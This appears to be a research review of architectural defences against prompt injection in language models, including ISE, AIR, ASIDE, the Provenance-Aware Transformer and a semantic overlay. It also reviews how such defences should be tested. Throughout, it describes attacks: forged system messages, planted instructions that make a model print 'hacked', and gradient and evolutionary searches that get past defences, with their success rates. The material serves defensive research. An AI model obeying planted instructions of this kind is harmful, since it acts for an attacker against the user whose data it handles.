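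Chat models receive some information about where text comes from, through special tokens that open and close each turn. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, argue that this signal may fade over a long text because only a few tokens carry it, and that attackers may discover the delimiters and exploit them. Software can prevent attackers from forging these tokens by keeping the genuine ones out of messages. But as Penman (2026) notes in *Semantic Overlays*, the tokens mark only the boundaries between turns. If a web page arrives inside a turn, everything on it is ordinary text, including a forged note from "the system".

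### A learned offset for each source

Wu and colleagues' method, ISE, adds a second lookup table with one vector for each kind of source: developer, user, outside data and the model's own output. The network receives the sum of the token's vector and the source's vector. If the vector for "delete" is (3, 1) and the vector for outside data is (0.5, −0.2), the word enters the network as (3.5, 0.8) when it comes from an email.

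Every token now carries the signal, and an attacker's text can't change it. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, the new table holds only 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 numbers, which the model learns during fine-tuning along with its other weights.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, on two versions of the same instruction-following data. One version was clean. The other included material with planted instructions, together with answers that ignored them. They then tried four kinds of attack, each meant to make the model print "hacked". Some attacks resembled the planted instructions in the training data, and others placed text at both the beginning and the end of the material. The table gives the average share of attacks that failed:

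| Training data | Familiar attacks, delimiters | Familiar attacks, ISE | New positions, delimiters | New positions, ISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50.60% | 66.35% | 50.72% | 61.06% |
| With planted instructions | 99.16% | 99.76% | 82.93% | 90.26% |

With clean training data, ISE improves robustness to familiar attacks by 15.75 points. Adding planted instructions to the training data improves the robustness of the model that uses delimiters by 48.6 points, which leaves almost nothing for ISE to improve on familiar attacks. ISE still adds 7.3 points against attacks in new positions. This result is more useful because a real attacker doesn't have to copy the training set. All of these attacks were fixed in advance, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ISE offers only limited robustness to adaptive attacks.

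### Repeating the signal at every layer

A signal that enters only at the input may fade as dozens of layers transform it. Kariyappa and Suh therefore add a signal at every layer. In their design, Augmented Intermediate Representations (AIR), each layer j has its own small table Sⱼ, and the representation of token i becomes

xᵢⱼ′ = xᵢⱼ + Sⱼ[kᵢ]

where kᵢ is the token's privilege level. Instructions from the developer and the user have the highest level, outside data comes next, and the model's own response has the lowest. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and AIR adds one more vector after the last of them. Three levels therefore need (32 + 1) × 3 × 4,096 ≈ 406,000 numbers, about 0.005% of the model's parameters.

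Kariyappa and Suh compare this with how transformers handle word order. Early transformers received each token's position only at the input. Many later ones use it in every layer's attention, which improved their performance.

Three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters were each trained in three versions, using delimiters, ISE or AIR. All three versions had the same training, which included planted instructions for the model to ignore, so any difference between them comes from how the signal enters the network. Gradient-based attacks succeeded 1.6 to 9.2 times less often with AIR than with the earlier methods, and ordinary performance hardly changed. This is good evidence that the design matters, but the ratio doesn't show how many attacks still succeed. For example, a ninefold reduction could take the success rate from 90% to 10% or from 9% to 1%.

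### Rotating the data

ASIDE, a method from Zverev and colleagues, rotates the embedding of every data token by 90° instead of adding a vector to it. It splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and replaces each pair (a, b) with (−b, a). For example, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The dot product of these two pairs is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0, so the data version of a token is at right angles to its instruction version. The two versions have the same length.

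An ISE offset is the same for every token and may be small compared with the embedding. The rotation moves each token's embedding by √2 times the embedding's length, so the change is always large. A rotated token could coincide with another token's instruction version, such as one stored as (−1, 3), but this is very unlikely in thousands of dimensions.

The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters, though the model needs some fine-tuning to learn what the rotated vectors mean. Learning a separate embedding for each data token would double the size of the embedding table and require a lot of training text with labelled sources, which ordinary web text doesn't have.

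Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They used about 52,000 ordinary examples with no attacks, so any gain in security would have to come from the design. For comparison, they trained standard versions of the models the same way, with delimiters and a prompt explaining which part of the input was data.

Their main measure is the separation score from the SEP benchmark. The benchmark puts a harmless extra question either among the instructions, where the model should answer it, or in the data, where it shouldn't. If a model answers 90 of 100 such questions when they are in the instructions, and also answers 30 of those 90 when they are in the data, its separation score is 60/90, or 67%.

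ASIDE raised the score by amounts ranging from 12.3 points for Llama 2 7B to 44.1 points for Mistral 7B. The models mostly remained as useful as before, except for Mistral, which answered fewer of the extra questions in the instructions. Penman puts that loss at 20 points.

The rotation also made attacks less successful, though not on every benchmark. On BIPIA, a standard collection of indirect injections, the average attack success rate across the six models fell from 14.7% to 4.9% for text attacks and from 15.3% to 8.8% for code attacks. For direct injection, the success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points on TensorTrust and 9.4 on Gandalf, both built from games in which players try to get past a model's defences. It didn't change on RuLES, which tests whether a user can make a model break its developer's rules.

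These averages combine very different results for different models. Against attacks like those Wu and colleagues used, ASIDE cut the attack success rate from 33.4% to 9.6% for Mistral but only from 44.3% to 43.7% for Llama 2 7B. On RuLES, the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 66.0% to 78.4% with ASIDE.

ISE did worse here than in the original experiments. On the indirect attacks, its average results were almost the same as those of the standard models. To see why, Zverev and colleagues trained a linear classifier at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B to tell instruction tokens from data tokens. With ISE, the classifier was perfect at the input, but in later layers it was about as accurate as on the standard model. With ASIDE, it was also perfect at first and remained the most accurate throughout. This fits the suspicion that an offset added only at the input fades in later layers.

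A classifier can find information that the model doesn't use, so Zverev and colleagues also tested whether the rotation affects the model's behavior. They ran 1,000 prompts with an instruction planted in the data through an ASIDE model twice, and in the second run they replaced the planted instruction's rotated embeddings with unrotated ones. The text was identical, but the model followed the instruction almost twice as often in the second run, so the rotation prevented nearly half of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded.

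### Limiting attention to untrusted text

The designs so far tell the model where text came from and leave training to determine what the model does about it. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, also restrict how much the model can draw on untrusted text. Their Provenance-Aware Transformer gives each token one of four labels, called rings:

- Ring 0 is the developer's instructions.
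- Ring 1 is text the model has already written.
- Ring 2 is the user's input and other trusted content.
- Ring 3 is untrusted content from outside.

Each ring has a learned vector, as in ISE. A learned scale multiplies this vector, so that training can strengthen the signal if the network's normalisation layers start to drown it out. The main addition is a bias in the attention score,

aᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + B[rᵢ, rⱼ]

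where rᵢ and rⱼ are the two tokens' rings and B is a 4 × 4 table that all the layers share. The table starts with a large negative number wherever the model's own text or the user's text would draw on ring 3, and with zeros elsewhere. Training then adjusts it.

Suppose a token attends to just two others, one trusted and one untrusted, and both have the same score, so each gets half the attention. Adding a bias of −5 to the untrusted token's score cuts its share to 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.7%. If an attacker finds words that raise that score by 5, the shares are equal again, so a finite bias can't provide the architectural guarantee that Zhang and colleagues claim.

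Training has two stages. The model first learns from 105,000 ordinary examples of conversation, school subjects, mathematics and code, with every token labelled. It then learns from about 60,000 more, of which 24,079 contain a planted instruction that the answer ignores. Zhang and colleagues compared the result with a model that had only the fine-tuning and none of the new components. These are the attack success rates for Llama 3 8B:

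| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Full design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples like the training data | 32.50% | 0.80% | 0.69% |
| PI-Attack, unfamiliar tasks | 21.30% | 2.32% | 0.03% |
| DataSentinel, unfamiliar tasks | 24.14% | 8.62% | 0.00% |
| Math-Tutor, unfamiliar tasks | 17.22% | 0.33% | 0.00% |
| GCG, white-box | 50.71% | 3.19% | 1.44% |
| NeuralExec, white-box | 48.44% | 19.69% | 1.56% |

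The full design reduces the success rate of GCG, the gradient-guided search over tokens from the previous section, from 50.71% to 1.44%. But fine-tuning alone accounts for 47.5 of those 49.3 points. The new components contribute more against NeuralExec, another gradient-based attack, where they lower the success rate by 18 points beyond the reduction from fine-tuning. They also help on some unfamiliar tasks. For Mistral 7B, the success rate on PI-Attack is 17.77% with fine-tuning only and 0.03% with the full design. The DataSentinel result is weaker evidence because it comes from only 58 attacks, five of which succeeded against the model with fine-tuning only.

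To find out which component matters, Zhang and colleagues set the attention bias to zero in the trained models. For Llama 3 8B, attack success rates on the first four benchmarks rose to between 68% and 90%, far higher than with no defence. They conclude that the bias is the main mechanism. That is probably true of the finished model, which learned to resist attacks with the bias in place. But the model trained without the bias also resisted most attacks, so the ablation shows only that a network trained with the bias relies on it.

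Skipping the first training stage hardly changed the attack success rates, but it made the model much less helpful. An AI judge preferred its answers to the original model's 28.7% of the time, compared with 48.8% for the full design. With fine-tuning alone, the figure was 58.1%, so the new components seem to have made Llama 3 8B somewhat less helpful. They made no difference to Qwen2.5 7B's helpfulness, and Mistral 7B was more helpful with them.

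A more serious problem is that the training data put only the planted instruction in ring 3 and the passage around it in ring 2, so the labels mark exactly which words are the attack. A real application wouldn't have this information, and if it did, it could simply delete those words. It would have to put the whole web page in ring 3, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model would then suppress the page's legitimate content too. The near-zero success rates are therefore a poor guide to how well the design would work for a task such as summarising a web page.

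### Marking text in a frozen model

Penman leaves the original model's weights unchanged. A semantic overlay is a set of small trained networks, called adapters, that run only at the positions the application has marked. At the input of every layer except the first, an adapter reads the token's current representation h and adds a correction:

h ← h + W_out( SiLU(W_g n) ⊙ W_in n )

Here n is h rescaled to a standard size, the three W matrices are learned, SiLU is a smooth activation function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. This correction depends on what the model has already computed about the token, whereas ISE and AIR add the same offset to every data token at a given layer. If the application marks nothing, the model runs exactly as before.

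For the main experiments, Penman trained 49 million adapter parameters for the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B. Most training examples use a passage with or without a planted instruction, and in both cases the target is the original model's answer to the clean passage. The overlay therefore learns to make the model respond as though the planted instruction weren't there. In other examples, the model has to quote marked text exactly, because a defence that made the text unreadable would be useless.

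An earlier version also had an adapter at the first layer that edited the token embeddings directly. It was as robust as the final version, but it quoted only 86.6% of marked passages exactly. The final version does not edit the embeddings and was trained on harder quotation exercises. It quoted all 500 test passages exactly. ISE and ASIDE also change the embeddings, but they retrain the rest of the model, which may allow it to adapt.

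The results are very good against attacks fixed in advance. On AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday tasks with planted instructions, the attack success rate fell from 99.0% to 0.5%. The SEP separation score rose from 24.3% to 98.8%, after Penman corrected a fault in the benchmark's grading. In AgentDojo, where a model uses tools over several steps, the attack success rate fell from 12.8% to zero, and the completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 90.7% to 89.7%.

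An attacker with access to the weights does much better. Penman ran GCG for 500 steps on each of 50 AlpacaFarm tasks, letting it choose 20 tokens separately for each task. With the overlay, GCG succeeded on 36 tasks (72%, with a 95% interval of 58% to 83%), and half of those successes took 69 steps or more. Without the overlay, it succeeded on all 50, almost always at the first step.

The 72% isn't comparable with the 1.44% for the Provenance-Aware Transformer. Zhang and colleagues searched for attack text that would work across many prompts, which is harder to find than text tailored to a single prompt. The models and tasks also differed.

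Penman then added adversarial training, using a faster attack because GCG was too slow to run inside the training loop. This attack changed the embeddings of the planted instruction by gradient steps, within a distance large enough to turn any token into any other. The training updated only the adapters. After 300 training steps, GCG succeeded on 7 of the 50 tasks, or 14%. In most of those seven, the model printed the attacker's text without really following the instruction, and Penman counts only one or two as clear cases of the model obeying it.

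The adversarial training had a small effect on usefulness but made it harder for the model to read marked text exactly. The model could still copy ordinary passages and identification codes almost perfectly, but it copied strings of random tokens correctly only 28.0% of the time, down from 92.7%. Penman suspects that adding copying tasks to the adversarial training would fix this, but hasn't tried it.

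Resistance to GCG also doesn't imply resistance to other attacks. PISmith, an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning, had ten attempts at each of 1,024 SEP tasks against an earlier overlay with the same adversarial training. An automatic judge counted 83.6% of the tasks as broken. In Penman's reading, the model followed a planted instruction or accepted a planted premise on 31.4% of the tasks. In the other broken tasks, the attacker's answer appeared because the model was doing its ordinary task on text the attacker had written. Even 31.4% is far too high for an application that handles private data.

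### How much is architecture, and how much is training data?

Penman's control experiments address this most directly. They train different additions to Qwen3.5-9B on the same examples. Three of them use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning that adds a small trained change to the model's weight matrices. LoRA affects how the model processes every token, while the last three additions in the table act only on the marked text. "Trusted questions answered" is the share of SEP's extra questions that the model answers when they appear among the instructions:

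| Addition to the model | Separation score | Trusted questions answered | AlpacaFarm attack success | TensorTrust attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 92.5% | 99.0% | 35.3% |
| LoRA, no marker | 97.8% | 63.8% | 14.4% | 11.6% |
| LoRA, text delimiters | 97.4% | 80.3% | 0.0% | 12.2% |
| LoRA, special tokens | 98.1% | 68.4% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| One learned vector per layer | 98.4% | 92.9% | 2.9% | 13.1% |
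| Small linear adapters | 99.0% | 92.8% | 0.0% | 10.1% |
| Semantic overlay | 98.8% | 93.1% | 0.5% | 6.4% |

Fine-tuning without a marker separates instructions from data nearly as well as the overlay does. By this measure, the training examples account for almost all of the gain, and the architecture hardly matters. But the separation score counts only questions that the model answers when they appear among the instructions, and the model fine-tuned without a marker answered just 63.8% of the questions placed there. It had partly learned to ignore extra requests wherever they appeared.

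In one example of the problem, the trusted instructions were to modernise the opening sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* and name the river that runs through London. An earlier LoRA version rewrote the sentence but did not name the river. The model with the overlay did both.

Markers alone don't fix this, since the LoRA version with special tokens had the untrusted text marked exactly and still answered only 68.4% of the trusted questions. The differences between the three LoRA versions mean little, because their usefulness varied widely during training. At most of the points where Penman tested the special-token version, it answered only 20% to 26% of the trusted questions, and the table shows its best result. All three additions that act only on the marked text preserved the model's usefulness. The benefit therefore seems to come from confining the change to the untrusted text, so that the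 model processes trusted instructions as it did before.

The exact form of the change matters much less. One learned vector per layer does nearly as well as the overlay on most measures. This method is close to Kariyappa and Suh's AIR, except that it keeps the rest of the model frozen. The small linear adapters have about 4% of the overlay's parameters and match it on everything in the table except TensorTrust.

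None of these controls had a white-box test, so they don't show how much the architecture contributes against a stronger attacker. One comparison suggests the architecture may not be essential. SecAlign uses ordinary delimiters and trains the model to prefer answers that ignore planted instructions. When Penman ran GCG on a published SecAlign version of Llama 3 8B, GCG succeeded on none of 20 tasks. With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as 17%, and the base model was different. But the result is at least as good as the overlay's 14% after adversarial training, and SecAlign needed no new architecture. However, when Penman used SecAlign's training method on Qwen3.5-9B with the overlay's training data, the model answered only 14.7% of the trusted questions.

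### What a correct label leaves unprotected

All of these designs depend on the application to label each piece of text correctly. An attacker who writes only text can't change the label, which is an advantage over delimiters written in ordinary words. But if the application marks a stranger's document as trusted, or if someone takes over the application, the defence doesn't help.

Labelling is easy in an email program, where it is always clear which text is an email. It is harder in a general chat, where a user may paste a web page and a request into the same message. Zverev and colleagues limit ASIDE to applications where each token's role is known in advance, and leave determining roles during a conversation to future work.

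Sometimes the developer or user wants the model to follow instructions in the data. If the trusted prompt says "follow the steps in the document", a model with Penman's overlay follows them, including any that an attacker has added. Penman described the overlay to another AI model and had that model try 222 attacks. Every attack that simply claimed authority, for example by posing as a system message, failed. All the successful attacks relied on a trusted prompt that told the model to use the data as instructions. Penman compares such a setup to a web server that runs code supplied by its visitors.

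It can also be unclear whether a model is using text or following it as an instruction. In seven of the AlpacaFarm tasks, all involving code, the model with the overlay wrote the planted command into the program it was producing. When asked to translate a line of Python into Ruby, another programming language, it added a line that would print "hacked!". The model was still doing its task, but the attacker's command would run when somebody used the program.

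Changing the software around the model can remove some of this risk. Penman describes a system called CaMeL, in which one model plans the actions from the trusted request alone and another model, which has no access to tools, reads the untrusted text. A separate program checks every action against rules. The protection doesn't depend on either model resisting an injection, but the system can't do tasks that require following steps in a document. With Claude 4 Sonnet, CaMeL cut the attack success rate in AgentDojo from 7.9% to 1.2% but also lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 86.6% to 74.2%.

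Marking text as data can also make it harder for the model to use. When the overlay marked every passage in a prompt, the model's accuracy on questions about those passages fell by 8 points at 16,000 tokens and 8.5 points at 32,000, with no clear loss at 2,000 or 8,000. Some of the wrong answers came from the wrong passage. The training examples were all much shorter than the prompts where accuracy fell, so training on longer prompts might help.

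False information is the hardest case, because an attack can succeed without containing any instruction. In one of Penman's tests, the planted text stated the attacker's claim as a fact, and the model repeated it in its answer. The overlay isn't designed to block such a claim, because it is supposed to leave the content of marked text usable, and the label records where the text came from, not whether it is true. The Provenance-Aware Transformer might block the claim by suppressing everything in ring 3, but then the model couldn't use the true information there either.

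## How should architectural defences of language models be tested?

Most of the evidence for the designs in the previous section comes from fixed collections of attacks written without those designs in mind. A design can do much worse against an attacker who targets it. For example, fixed attacks got past Penman's semantic overlay on 0.5% of everyday tasks, but the gradient-guided search GCG got past it on 72%. Image researchers can run AutoAttack as a minimum test, but language-model researchers have nothing equally reliable.

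### Why text is harder to test than images

Gradient attacks work less well on text than on images because tokens can't be changed by small amounts. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁰² different strings of 20 tokens, and replacing a single word can change a model's response abruptly. With the standard settings of the GCG attack, searching for one 20-token string takes 500 rounds of 512 trials, or 256,000 runs of the model.

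Even that much effort can miss an attack that exists. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work on the wording directly. Penman's runs of GCG, a gradient attack, broke none of 20 tasks against SecAlign. Nasr and colleagues used a search that rewrites ordinary text to attack Meta-SecAlign, a later model from much of the same team, and succeeded 96% of the time. The models and tasks differ, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a score of zero under GCG is not enough to call a model robust.

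Deciding whether an attack has worked is also harder. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label changes. With a language model, somebody has to read the response and decide whether the model obeyed the attacker, and researchers often leave this to another model. If that judge wrongly accepts a fraction q of responses, the chance of at least one false success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

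Penman ran into this problem with PIArena, a benchmark of realistic injections. Its adaptive attack uses a model to rewrite the injection, makes up to about 100 attempts per task, and stops at the first success. In one search, the benchmark's judge counted 91 of 36,318 responses as successful attacks, and a second judge rejected 81 of those. At that rate of about one error in 450 responses, 100 attempts would produce a false success on about 20% of tasks.

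These errors matter most for strong defences. The second judge confirmed 389 of 400 successes on the undefended model, but only 33 of 69 with the overlay. Penman then continued the search on every task without a confirmed success, after which the attack success rate against the overlay was 10.8% instead of 17.2%. The second judge checked only responses the first had accepted, so some real successes may be missing.

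Testers also need human attackers, who still find attacks that automated searches miss. In computer security generally, the best attacks mostly come from human experts. Adversarial images are the exception, because programs find them far better than people do.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Three add text to the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four use a separate filter to flag suspicious text, and two rely on a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Most of the original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero.

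Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack: gradient search, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks, an evolutionary search in which a language model proposes new candidates, and attacks written by people. For each defence, they picked the attacks they thought most likely to work. They used gradient search on only one of the 12 defences. They allowed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how little computing power it would take. More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

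Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two prompt-based defences had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but the evolutionary search beat both more than 95% of the time. PIGuard, the most resistant filter, still failed 71% of the time. The search's success rate against MELON, one of the defences with a hidden check, rose from 76% without details of how the check worked to 95% with full details.

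The human participants beat every challenge they were set, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a selected group of them. This comparison favours the people, because it counts a challenge as beaten if any one participant succeeded. But a real application may also face hundreds of attackers, and only one of them has to succeed.

None of the 12 defences in the study gives the network a separate signal about where each token came from, so the study doesn't show that architectural defences fail. StruQ comes closest, because it marks untrusted text with special tokens, but these are still part of the token sequence. The study does show that a low success rate for fixed attacks is a very poor guide to how often an adaptive attacker can succeed, and the results for ISE and ASIDE come only from fixed attacks.

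Source labels should help against some of these attacks. In most attempts against the trained defences, the reinforcement-learning attacker wrote text that looked like a system message, and a label outside the text would show that it wasn't one. Attacks of this kind all failed against the overlay. But some of Nasr and colleagues' successful attacks contained no claim of authority and looked like an ordinary part of the user's task, and a label may not stop those.

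A new architecture can also defeat old attacks without being any safer. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreaking Large Language Diffusion Models* that diffusion language models had seemed resistant mainly because the attacks were built for models that write from left to right.

### Faults in the benchmarks

Even fixed attacks can give misleading results if the scoring is wrong. Penman found several faults by running each example without the attack and checking whether the grader still reported a success.

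SEP's grader checks whether a model has answered the question planted in a passage by searching the response for a particular word. It also accepts that word inside a longer one, such as "pen" in "open". With the overlay in place, the grader counted 2.6% of responses to passages with no planted question as containing an answer. Requiring a whole word rejected more genuine answers, such as "bananas" where the expected word was "banana", than false ones. Penman's correction requires a whole word but allows common endings, which reduced the false reports to 0.9%.

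In the game behind TensorTrust, one player writes instructions that grant access to anyone who gives a secret code, and other players try to get in without it. The instructions can come before the attacker's text, after it, or both. The test program that Zverev and colleagues used for ASIDE had no place for instructions after the attacker's text, so it kept only 165 of the 776 examples. In 52 of those, the instructions never state the code. This affects the check for whether a defended model still lets in a user who gives the right code. An undefended model did so 89% of the time when the instructions stated the code and 58% of the time when they didn't, apparently by guessing. The check would therefore make a model that sensibly refused to guess look less useful.

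TensorTrust also lists some codes as correct that don't satisfy the game's instructions. For example, one set of instructions requires a physics equation followed by the name of an Inca leader, but the listed code leaves out the name. Penman therefore used all 776 examples to measure attacks, but measured access for legitimate users only on the 583 where the undefended model accepts the listed code.

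The next table compares the original and corrected methods for Qwen3.5-9B, with and without the overlay. In hijacking, the attacker gains access, and in extraction, the attacker gets the model to reveal the code:

| Measure | Model | Original method | Corrected method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, planted questions answered | Undefended | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| SEP, planted questions answered | Overlay | 2.9% | 1.2% |
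| SEP, separation score | Undefended | 24.0% | 24.3% |
| SEP, separation score | Overlay | 97.2% | 98.8% |
| TensorTrust, extraction | Undefended | 42.1% | 37.7% |
| TensorTrust, extraction | Overlay | 6.5% | 6.3% |
| TensorTrust, hijacking | Undefended | 50.9% | 35.3% |
| TensorTrust, hijacking | Overlay | 8.5% | 6.4% |

SEP's faulty grader hardly changes the result for the undefended model, but it more than doubles the overlay's apparent failures. Such errors can therefore change how the best defences rank, even if they barely affect the scores of weak ones. The correction helps Penman's own defence, but Penman reports results with and without it. Some errors remain after the correction. A judge model checked 314 attacks still counted as successful against an earlier overlay and found that 67 of the responses never dealt with the planted question.

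The hijacking figures reflect both the discarded examples and some differences in scoring. Attacks succeeded against the undefended model much more often on the 165 examples than on the full set, so success rates from the two versions aren't comparable. Zverev and colleagues compared ASIDE with standard models on the same 165 examples, so that comparison is fair, but less precise. For a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about four points on 165 examples, compared with 1.8 on 776.

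A grader can also make a model look more robust than it is. While building training data, Penman planted trivia questions in passages, and the undefended model answered 40% of them. After Penman removed the questions that the model couldn't answer even when asked directly, the rate rose to 68%. The model had seemed to resist many of the planted questions only because it didn't know the answers.

Sometimes an attack's measured success rate depends on what researchers count as success. Penman reports a rate of 0.5% for the overlay, counting a response only if it begins with the attacker's text. The rate is 3.4% if any response that acts on the planted instruction counts.

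### A testing protocol

A convincing test of an architectural defence would include these steps:

1. State the threat model. Zhang and colleagues do this clearly for the Provenance-Aware Transformer. Their attacker can put any wording into a web page or email, but can't change the developer's instructions, the source labels or the model's weights. In the strongest version, the attacker also knows the weights.
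2. Train the same base model on the same data with and without the architectural change, and repeat the runs. In one test by Zverev and colleagues, attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time against a standard Qwen3 8B, but the standard deviation across three runs was 29.3 points.
3. Compare the design with an ordinary model that has the best available training against attacks. SecAlign, for example, matched the Provenance-Aware Transformer on two of three sets of unfamiliar fixed attacks. On the third, it let through 6.9% and the new design let through none, a difference of just four attacks.
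4. Use fixed attacks, black-box adaptive attacks, white-box attacks and human attackers, and state the budget for each, including the number of attempts. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker with 100 attempts still has a 63% chance of success.
5. Check that the attacks work at all by running them on an undefended model, as Penman did with GCG.
6. Attack the labelling. The test should include documents with the wrong label and prompts that mix sources. It should also include the model's own summaries of untrusted text, because these can repeat an attacker's words. The Provenance-Aware Transformer would label such a summary as the model's own text.
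7. Measure usefulness, both with and without attacks. A detector called AttentionTracker stops every attack in PIArena, but on two of the benchmark's question sets its usefulness is at most 2% even when there is no attack.
8. Test several sizes and families of model. ISE lowered the attack success rate on TensorTrust from 31.3% to 19.8% for Qwen3 8B, but raised it from 28.2% to 49.7% for Mistral 7B.
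9. Have another team repeat the main results and design its own attacks.

In a white-box test, the attacker should target the labelled version of the model and know how the defence works. Penman's GCG attack targets the overlay directly, but Penman hasn't tried attacks that start from earlier stages of the defence's training. Researchers should report attacks that search for one string to use on many prompts separately from attacks that tailor a string to each prompt, because tailoring is easier.

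### How far have the published designs got?

The table applies the protocol to the five designs from the previous section. "Yes" means that somebody has carried out the step, whether or not the design did well. A dash means that the evidence in these two sections doesn't include the step, though somebody may have tried it.

| Step | ISE | AIR | ASIDE | Provenance-Aware Transformer | Semantic overlay |
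|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated threat model | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same model and data, with and without the design | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison with strong training alone | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed attacks | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Black-box adaptive attacks | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| White-box attacks | – | Yes | – | On one model | Yes |
| Human attackers | – | – | – | – | – |
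| Attacks checked on an undefended model | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks on the labelling | – | – | In part | – | In part |
| Usefulness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model sizes, in billions of parameters | 7 to 13 | 3 to 8 | 7 to 13 | 0.36 to 8 | 8 to 9 |
| Outside replication | Yes | Close variant only | – | – | – |

The overlay has been through the most steps and has some of the worst results under attack. These results don't show that it is the weakest design, because Penman attacked it in more ways than anyone attacked the others, and the adaptive attacks found most of its failures. The same attackers might well do better against ASIDE or ISE, particularly as the versions that Zverev and colleagues tested weren't trained against attacks.

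The Provenance-Aware Transformer has the lowest reported success rates under white-box attack, but Zhang and colleagues ran both attacks only on Llama 3 8B, and both searched for text to use across many prompts. Their table lists a 1.56% success rate for the second attack and their text gives 0.87%, though both are low. More importantly, nobody in this comparison has attacked the design with a search that rewrites text in response to the model's answers, the kind that broke Meta-SecAlign.

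Of these designs, only ISE has had a real independent test, and the results weakened the case for it. Zverev and colleagues found that ISE gave almost no benefit on average against indirect injections, although it did better than ASIDE on three of four direct-injection benchmarks for Qwen3 8B. The closest thing to a replication of AIR is Penman's control with one learned vector per layer, which was tested only against fixed attacks.

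Labelling has been only partly tested. For ASIDE, the only test is the experiment in which Zverev and colleagues removed the rotation from planted instructions. For the overlay, Penman moved the attack text outside the marked region, and GCG broke all 50 tasks, as it did with no overlay. These results confirm that the labels matter, but they don't measure how often a real application would mislabel text or how easily an attacker could make it do so.

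The table includes no tests in which people attacked these models directly. TensorTrust contains attacks that people wrote, but they wrote them for other defences and got no feedback from these models. Nasr and colleagues advise designers to spend time trying to break their own defence by hand and to make it easy for others to try too. Penman has released the trained adapters and a live demonstration, so other people can try to break the overlay without training anything.
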